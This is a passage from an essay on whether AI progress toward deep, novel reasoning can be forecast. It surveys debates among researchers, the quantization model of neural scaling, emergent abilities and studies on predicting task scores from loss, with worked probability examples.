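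Lunt compared a language model to a person who must write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything about the problem except the words written so far. Kokotajlo replied that such a person has had no practice. If they had a brain implant that wrote their thoughts into a text file, and a display showing the file, they would learn to think through the text after years of training. Kokotajlo accepted that they would be less efficient than other people, but compared them to the first aeroplanes, which were terrible by today's standards.

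The comparison to amnesia also overstated the models' limitations. The commenter Radford Neal pointed out that a Transformer's attention mechanism can use results the network computed at earlier tokens, so the model isn't limited to the words. Lunt replied that he meant the model has to repeat computation, not that it truly loses information. Repeating computation makes the model less efficient, which is a less serious problem than amnesia.

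His main answer to Kokotajlo is that every deep problem has its own search space. There is no efficient general strategy for exploring them all, and progress on one doesn't necessarily help with another. An AI would have to repeat the equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's training for each new problem, so recurrence alone won't be enough.

Kokotajlo and Lunt are partly addressing different questions. Kokotajlo shows how a model could sustain a long line of reasoning, which is serial depth, while Lunt asks where the new idea comes from. Much also depends on Lunt's word "necessarily". Many real problems have something in common, even if solving one arbitrary puzzle may not help with another. Somebody who has seen the colouring trick for dominoes will try it on other tiling puzzles. If habits of search carry over in the same way, each new insight takes less effort with experience, and Lunt's comparison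 with training from scratch overstates the effort needed.

### What justifies the induction?

Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion without any estimate of compute. In his dialogue with Demski, Benson-Tilsen set out his view in five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't implement these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't by default a bridge. Before we look at the evidence, then, general intelligence is probably a long way off.
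3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be fairly uninformed about the date, though somewhat inclined towards earlier ones.
5. An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over many years, which means long timelines.

Demski, who put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 at about 60 per cent, presumably rejects the third step. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by then at less than 4 per cent. He accepts that AI systems perform more and more tasks, but asks what justifies the induction from these to truly novel tasks. Someone might answer that the tasks have themselves become more novel, or that AI doesn't need to be creative because it can speed up human researchers. He asked Demski to pick an answer and defend it.

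He defines creativity as the ability to gain ideas "originarily", by coming up with them instead of copying them. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world. He says children largely work out the concept of a chair for themselves and attach the word later. This is depth in the sense of novelty relative to the thinker's own history.

He also thinks that when a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected, but fail to conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought.

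Suppose you give a 10 per cent chance that a system has general intelligence and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that a task can be done without it. If the system succeeds when either is true and fails otherwise, the probability of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. After a success, the probability that the system is generally intelligent rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 per cent, and so does the probability that the task never required general intelligence. More successes on similar tasks won't distinguish between the two explanations.

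Demski agreed with something like this. Fluent conversation had surprised him, because he had expected it to come with more understanding. But he also thinks there may be no missing update, and that understanding may come later because new technologies start out incomplete.

Benson-Tilsen also objects to Branwen's central claim, that a model must learn to reason in order to predict text written by people who reason. Mathematicians publish proofs but leave out most of the small failed ideas that came before them. The text therefore shows little of the process of discovery, and a model gets little training in it. This is a strong objection to relying on pretraining alone, but a weaker one to RL, where the model makes its own attempts, including failed ones, and a program rewards those that succeed.

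Demski's replies mostly concern how well models generalise. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from, and says these models reach GPT-2's level. He adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data, so models may fail on novel tasks because they are too small. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is much worse at language than a person.

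The fifth step is weaker than it sounds, because a forecast spread over many years still gives some probability to the next few. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates this probability with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will last at least t more with probability T / (T + t), so it has a 25 per cent chance of ending within T/3 years. Transformers are nine years old and deep learning is about sixteen, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as large as transformers within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. But the next large advance may not be the right one, and Benson-Tilsen thinks several ideas are missing.

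### Ladders and lookup tables

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, which Joar Skalse wrote shortly after the release of ChatGPT, collects ten arguments against relying on scale. Skalse says that he is not presenting his own view and that none of the arguments strongly refutes the scaling hypothesis.

One argument uses a lookup table that stores all its training text and, for any passage it has seen before, predicts the word that most often came next, or samples from the words that did. With enough text and memory, its predictions would become as good as predictions can be. Nobody thinks this is a practical way to build AGI, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different passages of just ten tokens. The argument for scaling therefore has to show how quickly a method improves, not just that it gets there eventually. The scaling laws do this for the loss, but not for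 reasoning.

Skalse also compares scaling to building a ladder to the moon. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, which is a better scaling law than any language model has, but no ladder will reach the moon. He gives examples from AI too. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, can correctly label 45 per cent of the images in a standard test, but they cannot reach 99 per cent. A search method that beats every human at chess does not beat every human at Go. Success at an easier version of a task is therefore weak evidence that the same method will solve the full version.

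These arguments apply to all three senses of depth. His distinction between memorising and understanding is mainly about novelty. A system that understands a problem gives reasonable answers to any input, while one that has memorised it is right only for inputs like those in training. His evidence was that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this doesn't show what later models can do.

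Ruthenis (2025) made the argument about more recent models in *A Bear Case*. He accepts the scaling laws but points out that they measure prediction, not general intelligence. He pictures a model's abilities as a scatter of points, each with a small neighbourhood around it, where the points are problems whose solutions are in the training data. He thinks models look more general than this because people don't have a good idea of what the data contains.

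Ruthenis argues that task length and novelty are connected because a long project builds up its own concepts, so a worker halfway through is thinking about things that no memorised template fits. He wrote in March 2025 that models were still terrible at staying on target during such projects. The time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured had been growing for years, but Ruthenis objected that their test environments were unrealistically clean.

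He also argued that if language models had any real generality, the simple agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out. Kokotajlo's point about practice is a good reply, because a skill that takes training won't show up in a model that hasn't been trained in it.

Evolution and neural-network training are continuous searches, in which small changes to a genome or a set of parameters can eventually lead almost anywhere. Ruthenis bases his forecast on the view that inventors search in discrete steps. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. He expects AGI to come from some currently unfashionable line of research, and guessed that the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years.

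He accepts, though, that performance may look continuous even when the design changes abruptly. A new approach often starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it once it is slightly better. His view therefore counts against extrapolating what one method can do, but not necessarily against extrapolating the best performance of any method.

He made one important exception. If AI solved mathematics, he wrote, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

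### Narayanan and Kapoor, then and now

In "AI scaling myths" (June 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, as Ruthenis did, that scaling laws describe only how well models predict the next word. New abilities had appeared with scale, but no law guarantees that they will keep appearing. If models can learn only the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks, though the loss could keep falling. Like Lunt, they were concerned with whether models can handle novel tasks. They called the evidence on this incomplete but leaned towards scepticism.

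They also warned that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and aeroplane speeds in the 1970s, largely because going faster no longer made business sense. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

The essay came out three months before o1. Its authors knew that AlphaGo Zero had learned from games it generated itself, but they expected this approach to work well only in exceptional domains, possibly including programming. RL on checkable problems has since let developers use more compute without more human text, so the limits on text matter less than they seemed to in 2024.

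Neither author has disowned the essay, which they still listed among their most important work in September 2026. But the emphasis has changed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that AI capabilities were improving rapidly and would keep improving on tasks with verifiable results. He even agrees that AGI is already here, if the term means being able to do a range of economically valuable tasks.

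He doubts that this extends to creativity. He thinks language models are "nowhere close" to the great scientific insights that connect unrelated fields, though he allows for a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. Ruthenis's exception was also for mathematics.

Narayanan's proposed explanation resembles Lunt's. People improve their mental representations of a problem while they work on it, so they can sleep on it and come back better equipped. Today's AI systems can't do this, he says, and research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting. He presents these as hypotheses that need testing, and adds that researchers don't yet know how to test creativity clearly.

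## The case that discrete steps add up to a smooth trend

Random events can be easy to predict in large numbers. A life insurer doesn't know which of its customers will die next year, but its estimate of the total is usually close. Lunt thinks nobody can predict when deep thinking will arrive, because breakthroughs come essentially at random. That might be true if deep reasoning depends on a single breakthrough, but if it depends on many small steps, overall progress might still be predictable.

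The steps could be skills a model learns in training or ideas researchers have about how to build models. The two need to be considered separately, because a fixed training method may add skills smoothly even if researchers find better methods at irregular intervals.

### Skills that a model learns whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered sequence might be one, and recalling a particular fact another. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most often useful ones first, and a larger model gets further down the list. They also assume that the k-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

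k^−(1+a)

where a is a positive constant.

If a missing skill adds one nat of loss to each prediction it would have helped, and no prediction needs more than one skill, then the loss above the floor equals the combined frequency of the skills the model lacks. The sum of k^−(1+a) over all k greater than n is roughly proportional to n^−a. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in model size.

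When a = 1, the first skill helps with 61 per cent of predictions, the second with 15 per cent, and the k-th with a share of 0.61/k².

| Skills learned | Loss above the floor (nats) | Drop from the next skill (nats) | Drop as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.000060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.00000061 | 0.1% |

The model learns each skill in a jump, but the jumps shrink faster than the remaining loss does. After n skills, the next one generally removes about a/n of the remaining loss, where a is a constant, so the curve looks smoother as the model learns more skills. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that learning is gradual.

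Now suppose the 1,001st skill is the trick behind the domino puzzle, which is to look for something that every move leaves unchanged. Learning it lowers the loss by less than a millionth of a nat. Researchers could fit the loss curve perfectly without knowing when the model will learn the trick or noticing when it has.

Michaud and colleagues say one could also forecast when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help it predict the training text. In their account, a model learns a skill once it has seen some threshold number of examples. If the threshold is 1,000 and the skill helps with one token in a billion, the text has to contain about a trillion tokens.

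I'd be easier to persuade of this for obscure facts than for deep reasoning.

The list is ordered by frequency, which doesn't measure depth. Branwen's claim that reasoning comes late because it helps only occasionally fits the model well, but knowing the birthplaces of minor footballers also helps only occasionally. A language model far down the list would be learning both at the same time.

Novel ideas are a bigger problem, because an idea that nobody has written down has a frequency of zero and so isn't on the list. A general skill of searching for ideas might be on the list, but published text gives little practice in it if, as Benson-Tilsen says, mathematicians leave out their failed attempts. RL also changes the frequencies. Training a model on millions of maths problems makes some rare skills common, so a forecaster who has counted those skills only in ordinary text will expect models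 to learn them later than they do.

### How well the model has held up

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. In each subtask, a small network saw 100 bits and had to say whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, with a different trio for each subtask. The network made no visible progress on a subtask for a while and then learned it quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory predicted that a subtask 100 times rarer would take 100 times as long to learn, but the relationship they measured implies only about 42 times as long.

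The results for language models were less clear. The researchers found that in Pythia, a family of open models, the average loss of the six smaller models fell as model size to the power −0.083, but the largest model didn't fit this trend. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. On some individual tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on several skills, but so can a theory in which learning is gradual. Some of the sharp drops may also only reflect randomness between training runs.

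Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how training on it would adjust the smallest Pythia model's parameters, then grouped tokens that called for similar adjustments. Many of the groups made sense, and their sizes fell with rank to the power −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, the same method gave an exponent of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4, so the rough agreement for Pythia is weak evidence. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

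Later work supports the claim of hidden jumps better than it supports the rest of the theory. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured. But a power law in the loss doesn't require discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives one from data made up of discrete clusters, and also from data on a smooth, low-dimensional surface that a network approximates increasingly well. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features squeezed into too few dimensions, and another part to errors that the model's layers reduce by averaging. The straight line on the chart is consistent with all of these accounts.

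The order of learning is also in doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Michaud co-wrote, describes a network trained on two skills, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer skill took only about twice as long to learn. The network made little progress on it until it had learned the common one, then learned it quickly. The paper calls this the domino effect. In its purest form, every skill takes equally long once its turn comes, so the thousandth arrives after 1,000 times as long as the first. Under the original theory with a = 1, it would take a million times as long. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the best settings mostly gave results between these two predictions, and the speed of learning depended on the optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters. So even if we knew exactly how often a skill helps, we couldn't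 predict when a network would learn it without also knowing the training method.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on each other. This matters a lot for deep reasoning. If a proof takes ten skills, a model can't complete it until it has learned the rarest one, and a model with nine may do no better than a model with none. The theory can include prerequisites, but forecasters then need to know what they are.

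Two other extensions make the limits clearer. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, and repeating text doesn't add new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets skills differ in the resources they take to learn and accounts for what an architecture can express. In that version, a more expressive architecture can make the loss fall faster with scale. But if an architecture can't express some long serial computation, no number of examples will teach it, and someone has to design an architecture that can express it.

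### Many small ideas or a few decisive ones

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects better architectures and methods to arrive fairly smoothly too. He set out his view in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and defended it in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mainly disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world, but much of the argument was about whether technical progress comes in jumps.

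Christiano gives two reasons why discrete steps mostly add up to smooth progress. Making a technology much better usually takes a lot of work, so one idea rarely changes performance by much. And where improvements are valuable, many people look for them, so somebody has usually found the easy large gains already. He expects big surprises mainly in small fields. The Wright brothers could surprise people because few others were working on aeroplanes, and the first aeroplanes weren't worth much.

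Christiano accepts that there are new ideas, but like Ruthenis, he expects a new approach to start out worse than the old one. He thinks that in an important field, people will notice the new approach and invest in it before it overtakes the old one. A forecaster can then follow the progress of both as continuous curves and see roughly when they will cross. Christiano thinks this happened with solar power, digital computers and deep learning, and expects the same if something replaces deep learning.

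Yudkowsky replies that one can nearly always find a predecessor in hindsight, but it may have performed much worse. A system built on 19 of 20 critical insights need not be 95 per cent as capable. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in computer Go. He also doubts that adding people always helps, since core research often gains little from a team of more than about fifty.

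Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our biology, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for general usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that technologies improve more steadily in the ways people are trying to improve them. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks it misses his point that some small changes in design produce a much more general ability. It's hard to draw conclusions from a single case, and this one could also support scaling, since human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

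Christiano's argument has a weakness that bears more directly on deep reasoning. Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1900, but plenty were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships. After any surprise, someone can therefore say that the relevant field was small, unless the forecaster named the field and the measure beforehand. A broad average of AI abilities will probably be smooth because jumps in its parts partly cancel out, but finding new ideas is only one of those parts and could still jump.

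### What "at random" implies

How much does randomness matter? Suppose that deep reasoning needs N more insights, and that researchers find them one after another at a steady average rate of r per year, each wait being independent of the others. One insight takes 1/r years on average, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also 1/r. The averages add up, so N insights take N/r years. For independent waits it is the squares of the standard deviations that add up, which makes the total spread √N/r. Relative to the average time, the spread is

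(√N/r) / (N/r) = 1/√N

This is 100 per cent for one insight and 20 per cent for 25. In the table, the average stays at 20 years and only the number of insights changes.

| Insights needed | Average wait for each | Relative spread | Range with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 100% | 2 to 46 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 45% | 10 to 32 years |
| 25 | 10 months | 20% | 15 to 25 years |
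| 100 | 10 weeks | 10% | 17 to 23 years |

Insights arrive at random in every row, as Lunt says they do, but the date goes from nearly unpredictable in the first row to more predictable than many building projects in the last. So Lunt's conclusion holds only if few insights are missing or nobody knows their rate. Ruthenis guessed that the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years. If that is an 80 per cent range, it is about as wide as the range for six or seven insights.

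The total time for many insights is still hard to predict if a few are much harder than the rest. Suppose that 24 of the 25 take a month each on average and the last takes 18 years. The average total is still 20 years, but the relative spread is 90 per cent, almost as large as if there were only one insight. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on the number of ideas in a successful AI system and still disagree about how the difficulty is distributed, with Yudkowsky expecting a few ideas to account for most of it.

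How researchers divide the work also matters. If they look for all 25 equally hard insights at once, with a steady chance of finding each, they have to wait for the last one, and the relative spread rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

Uncertainty about the rate doesn't average out. If a forecaster's estimate of the average wait per insight is uncertain by 50 per cent, the relative spread in the total wait for 25 insights rises to about 55 per cent, and for a million insights it would still be 50 per cent.

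### When the rate follows investment

The rate is unlikely to stay steady while spending on AI grows. Suppose that insights come in proportion to effort, and that effort grows at a continuous rate g. A wait that would last T years at today's effort then lasts only

t = ln(1 + gT) / g

If effort doubles every two years, g is 0.35, and the range for the single insight in the table narrows from 2–46 years to 1.6–8.2 years. For 25 insights, the range is 5.3–6.6 years. Growth in effort shortens the long waits most because later years contain much more effort than early ones.

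If researchers find ideas by running experiments, and more compute means more experiments, then the growth of compute gives some indication of when the ideas will come, even though compute doesn't produce them by itself.

Effort may raise the rate by less than this. If the rate rises only with the fourth root of effort, the range for one insight is 2 to 19 years. If new ideas get harder to find as fast as effort grows, the rate doesn't rise at all and the original table applies. Effort may also stop growing. If it doubles every two years for four years and then stays constant, the upper end for one insight is 13 years instead of 8. Finding out which of these cases is closest requires checking the actual record of algorithmic insights.

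### When nobody knows the rate

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for an unknown rate in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He treats the attempt to build AGI as a series of trials that have all failed so far. In the simplest version each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, is one trial. The forecaster picks a probability f that the first trial would have succeeded. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

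1 / (1/f + n)

Each failure lowers the estimate a little. With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened.

Davidson's central choice for f was 1/300, based on a rough comparison with other ambitious goals in science and technology. After 64 failures up to 2020, the chance of success in the next year was 1/364, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 per cent. With f = 1/100 it would have been 9 per cent, and with f = 1/1000 about 1.5 per cent. The result depends mostly on f, because six decades of failure lowered the central estimate for a single year only from 1/300 to 1/364.

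He also defined trials by growth in research effort or compute, so a year of rapid growth counts as more trials than a slow year. Across the different versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

The method deliberately ignores how close current systems seem to be. It counts the year that produced GPT-4 as a failure, just like a year in the 1960s. Although this seems to waste evidence, it makes the method useful to someone who agrees with Lunt, because it doesn't assume that shallow progress predicts deep progress. As with Lindy's Law, one can estimate a probability for the next ten years without knowing the rate, and here that probability is higher if the inputs are growing quickly.

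### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, suggests forecasting from a task's difficulty instead of from what AI can already do. The forecaster asks what the task requires, then when developers will be able to supply it.

The quantization model shows why starting from the task might work better. An estimate of how often the millionth skill is useful helps quite a lot in predicting when a model will learn it, while a list of the first thousand skills helps almost not at all. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach and Lunt's millionfold gap also start from the task, though Lunt guessed the size of the gap.

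It is hard to measure a task's difficulty without looking at whether AI has succeeded at it. Human effort is often a bad measure. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults at draughts than one-year-olds at perception and movement. A common explanation is that perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while skill at board games had very little time to evolve, so what feels easy to people may take a great deal of computation. The size of the search space doesn't work either, as the example of alphabetizing a hundred names showed.

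Researchers could test a proposed measure by using it to rank tasks in advance and then checking whether models solve them in that order. The measure wouldn't have to be very precise. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a 100-fold error in the estimated compute required shifts the predicted date by only 3.3 years. If growth slows to 1.5 times a year, the same error shifts it by more than 11 years.

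## Whether falling loss makes task scores predictable

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether the loss predicts a model's score on any particular task. If the two are only weakly related, we can learn little about a model's reasoning even from a perfect forecast of its loss.

### The emergence debate

In 2022, falling loss seemed a very poor predictor of task scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases where small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³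 FLOP, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task.

Sceptics of scaling can mistake a lack of compute for a flaw in a model's design. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected a fault in its architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

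But nearly all the tasks in the collection were shallow. Maths word problems with a few dependent steps came closest to deep reasoning. Writing out a chain of thought helped on these problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. If a score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a model can get steadily better at each digit while its score stays near zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two remedies the reply proposed, a smoother score and a larger test that picks up rare successes.

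Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake spoils the result, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The model then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

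A modest-looking improvement in accuracy on each step, from 80 to 95 per cent, raises the score on the ten-step task from 11 to 60 per cent. The same improvement barely changes the score on the 100-step task, where nearly all of the rise comes between 95 and 99.9 per cent accuracy per step. Someone who watches only the final score sees little change for a long time and then a sudden jump, which they could have predicted if they had measured accuracy on the individual steps and known how many there were.

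Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already falling in small models whose scores were close to random. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model gives a single answer and errors can't compound across steps. They also couldn't predict from the falling loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

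### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues developed the second remedy, PassUntil, which lets a model try a question repeatedly until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times, and divides successes by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 50,000 would both score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish them.

They then derived a formula for how the success rate should grow. The probability of writing a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, the success rate is

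exp(−c / N^α)

where c reflects how hard the answer is and α how quickly scale makes it easier. Taking the logarithm of the success rate, changing its sign and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line against log N, which a forecaster can extend.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used those up to 1.5 billion to predict the success rate of the largest. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, their best method predicted 5.987 per cent and the model achieved 5.990 per cent, an error of 0.05 per cent of the true value. The method's other three predictions were off by 1.7 per cent on questions about dates, 2.9 per cent on HumanEval with a second series of models, and 19 per cent on a task of naming films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest,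 whereas each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 increased compute about 70-fold.

These are all shallow tasks. The formula did worse on eight tasks in which a model has to learn a deliberately odd pattern, such as a strange way of writing dates, from four examples. On five of the eight, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, so there were too few data points to judge whether the formula held.

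Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that its success depends mostly on the best one. A mechanism that improves quickly with scale will eventually become the best, even if it is useless in small models and barely affects their scores. This could matter for novelty, because the task designers made these tasks unlike ordinary training text. If the explanation is right, extending the early curve would underestimate how well larger models cope with unfamiliar patterns. However, copying an odd date format is much simpler than having a new idea. The evidence is also thin, because each task has only 20 questions and Hu and colleagues only fitted these curves after the fact.

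### What the wrong answers do

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options already succeeds a quarter of the time. Scores on these tests are hard to predict, even though each question needs only one short answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

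A multiple-choice score is calculated in stages. The first stage takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this number rose reliably with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. The scoring program then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After this stage, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

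Loss on the right answer can fail to predict a multiple-choice score because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model picks the right answer. If one of them gets 0.5, the model picks that one instead. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, but the score is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

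With scale, models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the listed wrong ones, but by amounts that vary greatly from question to question. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a test, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer. The first remedy from the mirage paper isn't enough here, since the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option, didn't restore the relationship with compute either.

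This problem mostly doesn't affect deep tasks, such as writing a proof or a computer program, because they have no list of wrong options, but in these tasks errors compound from step to step.

### How often a formula fits at all

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores change predictably as loss falls. They used results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. A simple formula described the trend well on 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve whose steep part is hard to predict from its flat start.

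Tasks whose scores are hard to predict include HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. These tasks are shallow, so the difficulty of predicting scores is not limited to deep reasoning.

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text, and the choice of that text affects the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, which tests answers to a series of connected questions about a passage. When they measured loss on web text, the RedPajama models reached a given score at a higher loss than the C4 models did, but the order reversed when they measured loss on program code.

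They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found that three showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a smooth curve in the other, though one study offered fewer answer options. BoolQ showed no apparent trend in the study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a visible one in the study with a wider range.

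The 39 per cent figure could therefore change. Some of the failures come from noisy tests and narrow ranges, which better experiments could fix, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre's group found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks. An average is good enough for deciding whether a larger model is worth building, but someone who wants to predict a particular ability still has to establish that its score follows a curve.

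### One training run is one draw

Most scaling charts show a single model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what happens when researchers train the same model many times and change only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one study, researchers trained small Transformers on sums with up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on sums with 40. At many model sizes, some models could handle the longer sums and others mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the score for a single seed could rise smoothly or jump, depending on the seed, but the share of successful runs grew gradually.

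Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer. That measure is smooth, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain the groups. The quantization model likewise assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, but in Zhao and colleagues' results, which models have the skill also depends on chance.

There was also a real threshold. Models with one layer never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs first became common at three layers. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

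Suppose a model's chance of acquiring an ability is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four increasing sizes, and a company trains one model at each size. The ability then has a 10 per cent chance of first appearing at the smallest size, 27 per cent at the second, 38 per cent at the third and 23 per cent at the largest, and a 2.5 per cent chance of not appearing at all. Even a forecaster who knew the chances exactly could only give a probability for each size.

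Long addition has serial depth, because each digit can depend on a carry from the one before, but it needs no new idea once the model has learned the procedure. Zhao and colleagues' test on existing language models was much shallower. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the top layer's parameters with random ones, and continued training on mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the text, nearly all of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all scored at about chance or above. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10 per cent. The groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to answer with one of the listed options, which has little to do with reasoning.

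We don't know how much luck matters for frontier models, because training one 80 times would cost too much. In these experiments, luck mattered less as models grew, because most runs succeeded at the larger sizes.

### Long chains and their weakest steps

In the ten-step calculation, every step was equally hard. Hu and colleagues proved a theorem for tasks in which some steps improve faster than others. If each step's success rate follows their formula, with its own c and α, and the task's success rate is the product of these rates, then the task improves more and more slowly relative to the formula. They call this sub-scaling growth. It happens because the steps that improve quickly soon stop causing failures, so the remaining failures come from the slow ones.

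Suppose a small model succeeds at each step of a two-step task with probability e^−2, or 14 per cent, and so at the whole task with probability e^−4, or 1.8 per cent. If the first step improves with α = 0.5 and the second with α = 0.1, the whole task at first improves as if α were 0.3, the average of the two.

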